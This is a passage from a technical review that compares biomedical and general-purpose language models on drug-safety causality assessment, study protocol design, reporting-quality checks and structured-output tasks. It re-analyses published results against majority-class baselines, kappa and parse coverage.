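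The team's percentages for each class imply that the experts rated 65 of the 100 reports "possible" and 35 "doubtful". Always answering "possible" would therefore have scored 65%, which is 20 points above GPT-5.2's score before tuning and 7 points below its best score after tuning.

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, using the six-class WHO-UMC system. They built 55 cases from FAERS, with 337 drugs to judge, and accepted only cases with full start and end dates for every drug. Three experts judged each drug independently, and the majority decided its classification. Four general-purpose models then judged the same drugs under six prompting methods, with five runs each.

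Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, agreeing with the experts 80.4% of the time with its strongest prompt ($\kappa$ = 0.640). GPT-5.4 agreed 68.6% of the time ($\kappa$ = 0.495). The choice of prompt made only a modest difference for the Gemini models, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. The weakest combination of model and prompt agreed with the experts 58.3% of the time. Calling every drug an unlikely cause would have done better, since the experts reached that verdict for 60.8% of them.

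Gemini 2.5 Flash was good at the clear classes, recognising 90.5% of the unlikely links and 79.1% of the probable ones. It recognised only 27.7% of the links that the experts called possible, and classed most of the rest as unlikely or probable. In "possible" cases, both the drug and a rival explanation are plausible, so the model has to weigh them against each other, a skill that Question 5 of the Naranjo scale also tests. In Heckmann's two Naranjo studies, "possible" is the most common verdict, partly because missing information keeps the total scores low. The same model can therefore appear good at identifying "possible" cases under one procedure and bad at it under the other.

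### A system in which a person gives the scores

The highest figure under Naranjo comes from MARCA, a system that Lopez, Boccia and Sessa described in October 2026. It divides the work among four agents, each a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3.2) with its own instructions. The first searches PubMed for up to three articles about the drug and the event. The second checks whether the drug's official label lists the event. The third decides whether the event is a sign that others can observe, such as a rash, or a symptom only the patient can report, such as nausea. The fourth reads the case and the literature summary, then writes an assessment of whether the drug caused the event.

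Lopez and colleagues tested MARCA on 215 FAERS reports, which they split into 1,562 drug-event pairs. The final class matched the expert reference for 79.4% of the pairs ($\kappa$ = 0.587). However, a junior assessor, not the agents, assigned the Naranjo scores after reading what the agents had written. A junior assessor, apparently the same person, had also scored the cases for the expert reference before a senior expert reviewed them. If they are the same person, part of the agreement comes from one person scoring the same cases twice. The test shows how well a trained assessor can do with MARCA's notes, which may well be the most realistic way to use it, but not how well the agents would score cases on their own.

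Raw percentages need checking against $\kappa$. Agreement was 96.8% on both timing and objective evidence, but $\kappa$ was only 0.491 on timing because almost every pair scored 0. On objective evidence, the answers varied and still matched, so $\kappa$ was 0.922. On alternative causes, agreement was 85.4% and $\kappa$ was just 0.269.

That last result depends on the distinction between signs and symptoms. A rash is a sign, so the answer to Question 10 is in effect yes, whatever tests or examinations the report records. This convention is workable for reports with little detail, but it means the model classifies a word instead of looking for evidence about the patient.

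An extra experiment suggests how much such conventions matter. The team used retrieval-augmented generation to give a model examples of how the experts had scored other cases. They tested this on 60 pairs chosen because the first answers disagreed with the experts on timing, alternative causes or objective evidence. Agreement rose from 18.3% to 100% on Question 10 and from 65.0% to 83.3% on alternative causes. The size of the gain is unreliable because the examples came from the same set of cases as the test, and the team couldn't confirm that the saved scores were the model's original output. An improvement still makes sense, because the examples show how these particular experts answer, and neither a general-purpose nor a biomedical model would otherwise have that information.

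### Why these figures can't be ranked

The figures 34%, 63.3%, 72.0%, 79.4% and 80.4% do not show steady progress. The 34% measures adherence to every step, so it isn't comparable with the others. The table lists the other four beside the score for always giving the experts' most common verdict.

| Study and system | Cases and procedure | Same class as experts | Always the commonest class | $\kappa$ |
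|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heckmann and colleagues, May: Medicine-LLaMA-3-8B | 150 reports, Naranjo | 63.3% | 64.0%, if the experts called 96 possible | Not reported |
| Heckmann and colleagues, July: GPT-5.2 | 100 reports, Naranjo | 45.0%, or 72.0% after tuning | 65.0% | Not reported |
| Ha and colleagues, July: GPT-5.4 | 337 drugs in 55 cases, WHO-UMC | 68.6% | 60.8% | 0.495 |
| Ha and colleagues, July: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 337 drugs in 55 cases, WHO-UMC | 80.4% | 60.8% | 0.640 |
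| Lopez and colleagues, October: MARCA with a human scorer | 1,562 pairs in 215 reports, Naranjo | 79.4% | 55.5% | 0.587 |

The last three rows beat the constant answer and the first doesn't clearly do so, which is some reason to think the newer systems are better at telling cases apart. But the cases were very different. Ha's team required complete dates, without which Naranjo's second question is nearly unanswerable in most FAERS reports. The team also judged every drug a patient was taking, including many that were obviously unrelated to the event. In MARCA's test, one report supplied 371 of the 1,562 pairs, nearly a quarter, so the pairs are far from independent.

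The studies also differ in how well the experts who supplied the reference answers agreed. Heckmann's two experts agreed on every question and every final class in all 150 reports, under both procedures. Ha's three experts failed their first agreement trial and, after discussing their differences, still reached only 0.762 on a version of kappa for several assessors. In a 2007 study cited by the temperature paper, five senior experts judging 31 drug–event pairs reached a kappa of 0.05. The perfect agreement between Heckmann's experts may be partly a result of how many answers were "unknown", but it is unusual enough for this kind of judgment to need an explanation, and it is a poor upper limit to compare models against.

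A matched test would not be hard to run, because Heckmann's team has published the 150 reports, the prompts and the models' outputs from the biomedical study. Someone could give the same reports to Medicine-LLaMA-3-8B, its parent Llama-3-8B and a current general-purpose model, with the points for each answer written into the prompt. They could then report kappa beside the score for always answering "possible".

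## Designing drug safety and drug use studies

Reports of single cases can point to a possible harm, but they can't show how common it is. To find that out, researchers compare large groups of patients in insurance claims or electronic health records. This field, pharmacoepidemiology, also covers simpler studies of who takes a drug and for how long. The researchers don't assign the treatments, and the records exist for billing or care, so each study first needs a protocol that turns a loose question into exact rules for searching the data.

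*HARmonized Protocol Template to Enhance Reproducibility of hypothesis evaluating real‐world evidence studies* (Wang, Pottegård and colleagues, 2022) sets out what those rules must cover. A task force of two professional societies developed the template, HARPER, and *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a 2026 guide for junior researchers, still lists it. For each main choice, HARPER has a free-text section for the reasons and a table for the exact definition, so filling it in is a structured reasoning task. The choices in a protocol build on one another, unlike most of the Naranjo questions, which an assessor can answer in any order.

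### From a title to a follow-up period

Take an invented study with the title "Hip fracture in older adults starting drug A or drug B".

| Choice | Answer in the example | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Cohort: find people who start either drug and count later fractures | The question |
| Index date | Day of the first prescription for A or B | Design |
| Inclusion and exclusion | Aged 65 or over, with no earlier prescription for either drug and no hip fracture in the previous 365 days | Index date |
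| Exposure | Drug A or B, until 30 days after the supply runs out | Design, inclusion |
| Outcome | First hospital admission with hip fracture as the main diagnosis | Design |
| Follow-up | From the day after the index date until a fracture, death, the end of exposure or the end of the data | Index date, exposure, outcome |
| Covariates | Age, sex, osteoporosis, steroid use and falls in the 365 days before the index date | Exposure, outcome, index date |

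The study design depends on the index date, or time zero. Suppose researchers count someone as a user of drug A only after a third prescription, but start follow-up at the first. Anyone who dies or breaks a hip before the third prescription never enters the group, so drug A looks safer than it is. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. Adjusting for covariates can also bias the results. If drug A causes fractures by weakening bones, adjusting for bone density measured after the index date would hide part of the harm.

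A case-control design would change nearly every row. The researchers would start with people who had broken a hip and compare them with similar people who hadn't. The index date would become the date of the fracture, and the researchers would look for prescriptions before it instead of fractures after it. A model that chooses the wrong design can therefore give sensible-looking answers that don't fit the study.

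The title leaves many details open, though. For example, the look-back period could reasonably be 180 or 365 days.

### Four models and 46 titles

Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could make these choices. They used 46 public protocols: 16 from DARWIN EU, the European Medicines Agency's network for studies of health records, 15 others from the European regulators' HMA-EMA catalogue, and 15 from Sentinel, the US drug regulator's system. They asked the models nine questions based on HARPER, then a tenth about medical codes. Two of the researchers extracted the reference answers from the protocols, but the models received only the study titles.

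The general-purpose models were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and the biomedical models were Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 fine-tuned on medical questions. All four answered with least-to-most prompting, which splits a problem into smaller questions and puts each answer into a later prompt. The model first chose a design from the title. It then chose an index date using a prompt that included the design, and later chose the follow-up period using a prompt that included the index date and the outcome. This order reflects how the choices depend on each other, but it also means an early mistake can affect later answers.

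The team also tested GPT-4o with what they call active prompting. In the original method, from *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models* (2023), researchers ask a model the same questions several times, find those where it is least certain, and have people write worked answers to use as examples. The prompts that Zhang's team printed are instead long lists of requirements with partly filled-in examples. In one, the team tells the model to flag any criterion that causes more than 20% selection bias, which no one could calculate from a title. In another, they ask for time windows for the criteria in the previous answer, but they left that answer out.

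Even so, the choice between the two prompting methods made no measurable difference to GPT-4o's scores (*p* = 0.93). In their April 2026 preprint, Zhang and colleagues concluded that prompting strongly influenced performance. The journal version, published in September, omits this claim from its conclusion. It also reports that a plain prompt scored within 0.04 points of both methods in an early trial with GPT-4o.

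### Relevance to the original protocol

The main measure was relevance, a score from 1 to 5 for how well an answer agreed with the protocol. With least-to-most prompting, GPT-4o had a median score of 4 on eight of the nine questions for the HMA-EMA protocols. Across all protocols, the general-purpose models had a median of 4 and the biomedical models had a median of 3. Scores were lower and less stable for the DARWIN EU protocols, especially on outcomes and follow-up.

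The team also fitted a regression that allowed for some protocols being harder than others. Compared with GPT-4o, the 8B biomedical model had about a quarter of the odds of reaching any given score ($e^{-1.44} \approx 0.24$), and the 1.5B model had about one-fifteenth ($e^{-2.73} \approx 0.07$). The two biomedical models differ by 1.29 on the log-odds scale, nearly as much as the 1.44 between the 8B model and GPT-4o. Both had medical training, so that alone can't explain the gap between them. Size is one obvious candidate, as are their different parent models and training data.

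GPT-4o assigned the relevance scores, including those for its own answers. To check for bias, the two researchers who had extracted the reference answers reviewed 347 of the scores without knowing which model had written each answer. They agreed with each other and with GPT-4o every time. Perfect agreement is surprising on a five-point scale, and the paper's account of the check is confusing, because it describes the reviewers as unable to see GPT-4o's scores but also as judging whether they agreed with them. The 100% may include differences of one point, which the study elsewhere counts as acceptable agreement. A second, independent check would be useful, although the gap between the models is probably too large for grading errors to explain.

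A low score doesn't always mean a poor design. An answer with a 180-day window may be sound even if the protocol uses 365 days. *Large Language Models in Randomized Controlled Trials Design* found a similar pattern when general-purpose models designed trials, with exclusion criteria and outcome time frames differing most from the published versions. Real trials vary a lot on both. Guidance from the user can help. *POET* (2026) found that generating eligibility criteria worked consistently better when a clinician indicated the kind of criterion to add than when the model had no guidance.

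### Scoring the justifications

Two pharmacoepidemiologists rated the logic of each justification from 1 (illogical or inconsistent) to 5 (coherent, well supported and methodologically rigorous). They discussed every item and agreed on one rating, so there is no measure of how often they would have differed. They left the rating blank when an answer had no justification they could assess. They rated 67.5% of the answers expected from general-purpose models but only 14.7% of those expected from biomedical models.

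How one treats the blanks decides the result. If a share $c$ of the answers has ratings that average $m$, and every other answer counts as $v$, the overall mean is

$$c\,m + (1 - c)\,v.$$

For the biomedical models, counting each blank as a 1 gives $0.147 \times 4.16 + 0.853 \times 1 \approx 1.47$.

| Treatment of blanks | General-purpose mean | Biomedical mean |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 4.56 | 4.16 |
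| Count each as 1 | 3.40 | 1.47 |
| Count each as 5 | 4.70 | 4.88 |

The two groups look similar in the first row, but it compares most of the general-purpose answers with a small selection of the biomedical ones, probably the better ones. The second row is closer to what a user would experience, since a missing justification doesn't help someone who has to defend a protocol. It may be slightly too strict, because about 15% of the relevance scores are also missing in both groups, so some of the blanks may be unrelated to the justification.

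GPT-4o separately labelled whether each model's reasoning agreed with the reference. Leaving out the answers that partly agreed, it marked 70.7% of the general-purpose answers and 20.2% of the biomedical ones as agreeing.

The error counts help explain the blanks. The most common error, with 189 cases, was an irrelevant question that the model made up. Missing justifications came next with 105, followed by 36 overlong answers and 11 failures to follow the intended procedure. In one example from the preprint, a model prompted for a study's outcome instead wrote a new question about data collection, gave several possible answers and picked "D". In another, a model prompted for covariates listed several sets and chose "E" without giving a reason.

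These look like the effects of training on multiple-choice exams, and they are the study's best hint that medical training did some damage. But they may have another cause. In the first example, the model also wrote labels for both sides of a conversation, which can happen when a user doesn't apply a model's chat template or specify where its output should stop. The model card, QuantFactory's *Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B-GGUF*, includes code for both. Without these steps, the original Llama 3 might have rambled too.

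### Turning a design into codes

To find patients with a hip fracture in a database, researchers must first list the codes that identify one. Protocols therefore include code lists from systems such as ICD-10 for diagnoses, ATC for drugs and HCPCS for procedures and supplies. A study will miss patients if its list omits a code and include the wrong ones if a code is too broad.

All the models had low agreement on medical codes. The highest in the preprint was 28.6%, from DeepSeek-R1 on ATC codes in the HMA-EMA protocols. GPT-4o reached 22.2% on HCPCS codes in the Sentinel protocols.

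In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues sorted the mistakes for three combinations of model and prompt. Of 477 code mappings, 113 matched the protocol and 364 didn't, including 268 omissions. Another 62 of the mismatches were mostly valid codes from SNOMED CT or RxNorm, two widely used medical vocabularies, where the protocol used identifiers from a shared database format called OMOP. Zhang and colleagues describe these as differences of convention, not errors, but still count them in the 364. Excluding them raises agreement from 23.7% to 27.2%, which is still poor.

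Only five of the codes were malformed or nonexistent, whereas Dada and colleagues found that medical versions of Llama 3 invented diagnosis codes. With least-to-most prompting, about half of the codes GPT-4o gave were right (precision of 0.52), but it found only 28% of the codes in the protocols. A lookup table could supply many of the missing codes once the model has named the condition, and Zhang's team recommends curated dictionaries and automatic checks for this step.

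### Does the task need method more than vocabulary?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that designing a study depends at least as much on methodological reasoning as on medical vocabulary, and that this favours general-purpose models. This is partly convincing, because the biomedical models' most common failures were inventing questions and leaving out reasons, and knowing more drug names wouldn't fix either. But when a model doesn't answer the question, its output doesn't show whether it can reason about study design.

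In *TrialDesignBench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning steps more directly. They asked five general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5, to choose statistical designs for 617 early cancer trials meant to find a suitable dose. The reference answers came from a decision tree of experts' rules. The team measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate across design types so that common ones don't dominate.

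The models averaged 0.307 when given details from the trial documents. The average rose to 0.547 when they instead answered the tree's yes-or-no questions one by one, with reasons, and a program followed the branches. Some improvement was almost guaranteed because the same tree defined the right answers. Still, the size of the gain supports the idea that models often lack a procedure.

The models also lacked facts. When Tang's team kept the original prompt but added details that experts had inferred about each trial, the score rose to 0.531, almost as much as with the tree. Using both raised it to 0.728. The models made most of their mistakes on one question, whether side effects appear late relative to how quickly patients join the trial. Answering it takes some knowledge of the drug and the disease. Method and subject knowledge therefore helped about equally on this task, but the study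 included no biomedical models, so it doesn't show which kind of model would supply them better.

### Training on design decisions

Language models can also be trained directly on medical study design. In *Benchmarking and developing large language models using one million clinical trials*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B on tasks drawn from trial records and reviews. They used supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning for tasks with checkable answers, such as calculating how many patients a trial needs.

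The trained Qwen model beat its parent on all eight tasks in the study. It scored 87.1% on choosing eligibility criteria, compared with 84.4% for OpenAI's o3-mini and at most 72.6% for the other general-purpose models. The trained Llama model scored 90.0% on choosing treatment groups, compared with 86.3% for GPT-4o. The Llama model's sample size estimates were off by 356 patients on average, and GPT-4o's were off by 452. So an 8B model with the right training can outperform a much larger general-purpose one on design choices.

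Scoring well on these tasks is considerably easier than writing a protocol. For criteria, treatment groups and endpoints, the model picks one of four descriptions, and the wrong ones come from other trials. It can probably find some of the right answers by matching drug names with the title. Both models were also trained on the same kinds of question about older trials. Training helped less with explaining why a trial had stopped early, where the better model was right only 31.1% of the time.

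An older experiment, *Panacea* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2024), had models write the criteria, treatment groups and outcomes themselves. BioMistral's answers were closer to the real ones than Mistral's, and those of the Panacea model, a version of Mistral trained on trial documents, were closer still. The main scores measured overlap in wording, which favours a model that has learned how trial registries phrase things. When the steps were chained, every model did worse building on its own earlier answers than on the correct ones, so the weakness of least-to-most prompting affects both biomedical and general-purpose models.

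### A fair test of biomedical training

Of the four models in Zhang's study, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote better first drafts and were far more likely to explain them. None of the four could be trusted to finish a protocol alone. According to the journal version, the study can't show the effect of biomedical training, for several reasons.

The general-purpose models were far larger and ran at full precision. The team ran a quantised version of the 8B model, which stores its parameters with fewer bits to save memory and can lose some accuracy. They chose the models and prompts by testing combinations on only three protocols, but added DeepSeek-R1 without including it in the scored prompt comparison. Some of the protocols may also have been in the models' training data, since most date from 2023 and GPT-4o's data runs to October of that year.

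The biomedical models weren't strong examples of their kind, either. A single Hugging Face contributor, Irathernotsay, uploaded the smaller one, *qwen2-1.5B-medical_qa-Finetune*. For the larger one, QuantFactory's card describes a custom dataset of more than 500,000 entries without naming its sources, and reports tests only on exam-style questions. It lists 2,000 training steps of 32 examples each, or 64,000 examples in total. This is about an eighth of the dataset, unless each example combined several entries.

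The card also lists the parent model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so a matched test was possible. Both models should run at the same precision, with the same prompts and the correct chat template. It would help to add a third model, made by fine-tuning the same parent for just as long on general questions. If both fine-tuned models did equally badly, the medical content would be an unlikely cause. Repeating the test with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and a medical model built from it would show whether size changes the result.

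The test should use protocols written after all the models' training ended, and give the models the research question and data source as well as the title. Graders who didn't write the reference answers should accept other sound designs and count a missing justification as a failure. Each model should answer every question twice, once building on its own earlier answers and once building on the protocol's. If the biomedical model falls behind its parent only when it builds on its own answers, it probably knows enough to make each choice but has trouble keeping its choices consistent.

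## Judging a supplied document and answering in a required format

The models in the protocol study had only a title, so they had to supply most of the facts themselves. Other structured tasks include the facts in the prompt, as an abstract, a patient's record or a web page. Stored medical knowledge should help less on these tasks than on an exam, and any loss in the ability to follow instructions should hurt performance more.

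### Checking trial abstracts against a reporting standard

CONSORT is the most widely used checklist of what an article about a randomised trial should report, and it has a shorter version for abstracts. Laï-king and Paroubek (2025), in *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models*, turned that version into yes/no questions, such as whether the title identifies the study as randomised. They took abstracts that experts had already assessed for two earlier studies, one on Covid-19 trials and a larger one on preventing depression in children and adolescents. This gave them 4,272 pairs of an abstract and a question. (The paper is a translation of a 2024 French article, so the models are from that time.)

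The models needed almost no formatting skill, because a program searched each model's twenty most probable tokens and took the first "yes" or "no" as the answer. If it found neither, the answer counted as wrong. Some prompts included one, three or five solved examples, and some had the model write a short explanation before answering.

BioMistral, Meditron and OpenBioLLM did worse overall than their general counterparts, Mistral, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Laï-king and Paroubek find this surprising, since the medical models had trained on articles very similar to the test articles. They suggest that most of the criteria require only a search through the abstract, which general models already do well, rather than special medical knowledge. They plot the accuracies as bars without giving the numbers, so it's hard to say how large the gaps were.

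Badly formatted answers can't explain much of the difference, because the program would accept a "yes" even if it was only the model's twentieth choice. But the pairs weren't well matched. The team used instruct versions of the general models where they existed, while Meditron was trained from raw Llama 2. They also compared each model's best score across all the prompting methods, but models that couldn't fit the solved examples into their prompts had only one method.

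The general-purpose Mixtral-8x22B scored highest, at 85%, when given five explained examples. Always answering "no" would have scored 70% on the depression abstracts and 52% on the Covid-19 ones. The 85% is less impressive than it sounds because Mixtral did best mainly on criteria where nearly every abstract had the same answer.

Laï-king checked 100 of the model's correct answers and found a sound explanation for 99. In 100 wrong answers, the most common problem was misunderstanding the question, but the model also sometimes invented evidence. It once justified a "yes" by claiming that a title ended with "randomized controlled study" when the title didn't contain those words. Some of the questions were also hard for people. When the experts in the depression study judged whether an abstract described the trial's design, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.38.

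An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *A hybrid framework with large language models for rare disease phenotyping*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2024) used a dictionary program to find 362 possible mentions of rare diseases in 200 discharge summaries. A language model then had to decide whether each patient had the disease, because the program couldn't use a phrase like "does not have Huntington's disease" to rule the disease out, or detect when "PID" meant pelvic inflammatory disease instead of a rare immune disorder.

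| Model | No examples, F1 | With a definition of the disease, F1 | With solved examples, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.4 | 56.5 | 58.9 |
| BioMistral | 52.2 | 53.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.3 | 68.3 | 74.9 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55.7 | 55.5 | 67.3 |

Adding a definition of the disease barely changed the scores, which suggests that missing knowledge wasn't the main problem. Solved examples helped all four models, especially the medical ones. BioMistral caught up with Mistral, and OpenBioLLM's deficit shrank from 12.7 points to 7.7. Wu and colleagues attribute the medical models' poor results partly to a limited understanding of the instructions, and the gains from examples fit that explanation. With only 362 mentions, though, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

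### When the documents contradict each other

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence for medical models on this kind of task. It pairs web pages that give opposite answers to 81 health questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight. Each of the 920 cases has a correct page, an incorrect page and an answer backed by scientific evidence. The pages average more than 2,300 words.

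Each model answered with no page, with either page alone, and with both pages in each order. Prompts with a page instructed the model to answer only "YES" or "NO" based on the page. The team compared the probabilities of those two words, so a model couldn't fail by writing something unreadable. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three medical models and their parent models.

| Pages in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meditron3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | BioMed-Llama-3.2-1B |
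|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 82.4 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 38.3 | 33.8 |
| Correct | 70.0 | 91.1 | 76.7 | 87.6 | 28.6 | 48.3 |
| Incorrect | 37.8 | 60.8 | 54.7 | 41.5 | 26.0 | 35.2 |
| Correct, then incorrect | 59.6 | 79.6 | 66.0 | 70.2 | 27.0 | 51.4 |
| Incorrect, then correct | 54.4 | 79.8 | 68.5 | 63.2 | 27.6 | 57.3 |

Zhang and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that biomedical models are better at using correct information and resisting incorrect information. All three medical models made better use of the correct page, by 10.9 to 21.1 points, but only two were better at resisting the incorrect page. The third, the medical Qwen, was 13.2 points worse at this than its parent.

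However, the true answer is "no" in 73.5% of the cases, so a model that always said "no" would beat Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct even when Llama had the correct page in front of it. The published scores make it possible to check how much this matters. Let $a$ be the share of "no" cases a model gets right and $b$ the share of "yes" cases. Its accuracy is

$$A = 0.735a + 0.265b.$$

The team also reports macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two answers. With $x = 0.735a$ and $y = 0.265b$, it is

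$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2x}{2x + 1 - A} + \frac{2y}{2y + 1 - A}\right).$$

Together, these equations give approximate values for $a$ and $b$. (The row for the incorrect page is missing below because two different solutions fit the parent's scores.)

| Pages in the prompt | Parent, "no" cases right | Parent, "yes" cases right | Meditron3-8B, "no" cases right | Meditron3-8B, "yes" cases right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
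| None | 70% | 100% | 89% | 65% |
| Correct | 59% | 100% | 97% | 76% |
| Correct, then incorrect | 47% | 94% | 89% | 54% |
| Incorrect, then correct | 43% | 87% | 92% | 46% |

The parent model is heavily biased towards "yes", while Meditron3-8B is biased towards "no", which is correct in about three quarters of cases. If "yes" and "no" cases counted equally, Meditron3-8B's lead with conflicting pages would shrink from 20 and 25 points to about 1 and 4. Its lead with the correct page would shrink from 21 points to about 7, and with no page it would trail its parent by about 8. So most of its apparent skill at handling contradictions comes from its shift towards answering "no".

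The Qwen pair is better evidence that medical training helped. By the same calculation, when given the correct page, the medical Qwen got about 88% of the "no" cases and 87% of the "yes" cases right, compared with 77% and 75% for its parent. Because accuracy rose on both, a change in preferred answer can't explain the gain, which reflects better reading of the document.

Whether a model should resist a wrong page depends on the task. The instruction was to answer from the page, so a model that gives the right answer when the page is wrong has not followed it. Someone asking for health advice would welcome that, but a hospital extracting facts from a patient's record wouldn't. Averaged over the two prompts with a single page, Meditron3-8B gave the page's answer 65% of the time and its parent 66%. The medical Qwen did so 73% of the time, compared with 61% for its parent. The Qwen model's medical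 training therefore made it more faithful to the supplied evidence, but also more likely to answer wrongly when that evidence was bad.

The test has no "unknown" option and doesn't score reasons. Meditron3-8B did well on it, but in the tests by Dada and colleagues it identified only 7.3% of the cases where a record didn't contain the answer.

### Weighing studies and choosing a label

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind 100 systematic reviews and asked 284 questions about the reviews' conclusions, such as whether a device prevents more strokes than drugs do. For each question, the model had to write a rationale and a full answer with citations, then fill a final field with one of five labels: higher, lower, no difference, insufficient data or uncertain effect. The answer was marked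 wrong if that field didn't exactly match the correct label.

Medical fine-tuning didn't improve on the parent model's score in any comparison, and it lowered the score in most. OpenBioLLM-8B never produced a valid label, so it scored zero. But the general-purpose Llama 3 8B and both of the far larger Llama 4 models also produced valid labels less than 60% of the time, so medical training can't be the only reason that models fail to produce them.

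Even among valid answers, only 58.1% were correct on average. Every model did badly on "uncertain effect", usually because it chose a more definite answer that looked plausible. Polzak and colleagues found that HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, a medical reasoning model, gained 24.8 points when they supplied only abstracts instead of full articles. They had limited it to 16,000 tokens of input at a time, compared with 131,000 for the Llama 3.1 models, so it had to process long articles in pieces. Some of the medical models' losses may therefore come from trouble with long inputs.

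### Counting the answers that a program can read

In *HypothesisMed*, Manik and Wang (2026) measured format and correctness separately. They gave four models 1,000 questions each from MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. Three of the models are general-purpose: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the smaller Phi-4-mini-instruct, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which is trained to reason at length before answering. The fourth is BioMistral.

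The study used a direct prompt, a chain-of-thought prompt and a structured prompt. The structured prompt required a single JSON object containing the chosen option, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a status label for the set of options. The label was "valid" if the options included one best answer, "incomplete" if the right answer seemed to be missing, and "contradicted" if the options clashed or repeated each other.

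Parse coverage is the share of outputs from which the program could extract a valid option. An unreadable output counts as wrong, so

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{parse coverage} \times \text{accuracy on parsed answers}.$$

The last column of the table comes from dividing the first score by the second.

| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Parse coverage | Accuracy on parsed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
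| Qwen2.5-7B | Chain-of-thought | 60.0% | 94.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Structured | 56.2% | 98.6% | 57.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | Chain-of-thought | 48.2% | 79.2% | 60.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | Structured | 49.4% | 93.1% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | Chain-of-thought | 7.1% | 23.7% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | Structured | 34.1% | 57.9% | 58.9% |
| BioMistral | Chain-of-thought | 12.5% | 32.0% | 38.9% |
| BioMistral | Structured | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2 of 12 right |

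With the structured prompt, the program could parse 12 of BioMistral's 3,000 answers. This capped BioMistral's accuracy at 0.4%, regardless of its medical knowledge. Twelve answers are far too few to measure that knowledge.

The chain-of-thought results are more useful for estimating how much of the gap comes from format. Qwen led BioMistral by 47.6 points. If BioMistral had matched Qwen's parse coverage and been right equally often on the extra answers, it would have scored $0.944 \times 0.389 = 36.7\%$, closing 24 points of the gap, or about half. With BioMistral's coverage, Qwen would have scored $0.320 \times 0.636 = 20.4\%$, a loss of 40 points, or about five-sixths of the gap. The two estimates differ because coverage and correctness multiply, so an extra readable answer raises the score more for a model that is usually right. Either way, format explains a large part of the gap but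 leaves a substantial part unexplained.

BioMistral's readable answers might have come from harder questions, which would make its 38.9% unfairly low. Manik and Wang also combined each model's answers to the three prompts by majority vote and reported the results separately for each question set, which allows a partial check. Only 103 of BioMistral's 999 readable combined answers came from PubMedQA, the set on which Qwen did best. With the same mix of question sets, Qwen would have scored about 59.5%, compared with BioMistral's 39.2%. That leaves a gap of about 20 points, although BioMistral's readable answers could still have come from harder questions within each set.

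### Was medical training to blame?

Manik and Wang compared BioMistral with Qwen2.5, a newer model from a different company, but didn't test BioMistral's parent, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, so their experiment can't show that medical training caused BioMistral's trouble. Dada and colleagues found that BioMistral and its parent performed almost equally well on clinical tasks, so Mistral might have failed to produce the JSON too. Manik and Wang also warn against reading the result as a lack of biomedical knowledge. The result does show that BioMistral, used this way, would be useless in a system that needs answers it can parse.

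Another objection is that the team cut every output off at 512 tokens. A model that writes a long explanation can run out of tokens before it reaches its answer. The limit very likely hurt the DeepSeek model, and it may account for some of BioMistral's lost chain-of-thought answers. But the JSON object takes only a few dozen tokens, so BioMistral had plenty of room for it. With the direct prompt, which asked for hardly any reasoning, BioMistral's coverage was just 1.5%, and a higher limit probably wouldn't have raised it much.

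DeepSeek, which has no medical training, also failed at this. It has more than four times as many parameters as BioMistral, but the program could read even fewer of its chain-of-thought answers. When DeepSeek completed the structured form, it was right 58.9% of the time, slightly more often than Qwen. Its problem was mostly producing a readable answer, while BioMistral also did poorly on the answers the program could read.

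### What would change with a different setup

Constrained decoding, applied to the whole JSON object, would bring parse coverage to 100%. If each model's unreadable chain-of-thought answers were as good as its readable ones, BioMistral would then score about 39% and Qwen about 64%. The real figures could differ, since forcing a format on a model may change its answers. Still, constrained decoding closed much of the gap for some medical models in tests by Jeong and colleagues, so it is worth trying before rejecting a model for bad formatting.

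A response in the required format can still be wrong. Manik and Wang tested this with Qwen and Phi-4-mini, the two models that reliably supplied status labels. They made 12,000 test items by leaving some questions intact, deleting the right answer from others, and duplicating it in the rest. Qwen supplied a label every time but chose the right one for 30.7% of the items, and Phi-4-mini chose the right one for 41.7%. The correct label for half of the items was "contradicted", so a program that always gave that label would have beaten both models. When the right answer was missing, Qwen identified this 9.1% of the time. Neither model has had a medical training stage, so choosing an answer when none is right isn't unique to medical models.

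A longer output limit would mainly help models that reason at length. For DeepSeek, it could raise both coverage and accuracy, because the few answers that fit within 512 tokens may not reflect what it can do.

The effect of the chat template is the hardest to predict. A chat template is a fixed layout with special markers for where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. A model trained with one layout may not process plain text as a request, so it may continue the text, repeat the question or fail to stop. A template mismatch like this could explain why Medicine-LLaMA-3-8B tended to copy the question back in the causality assessments.

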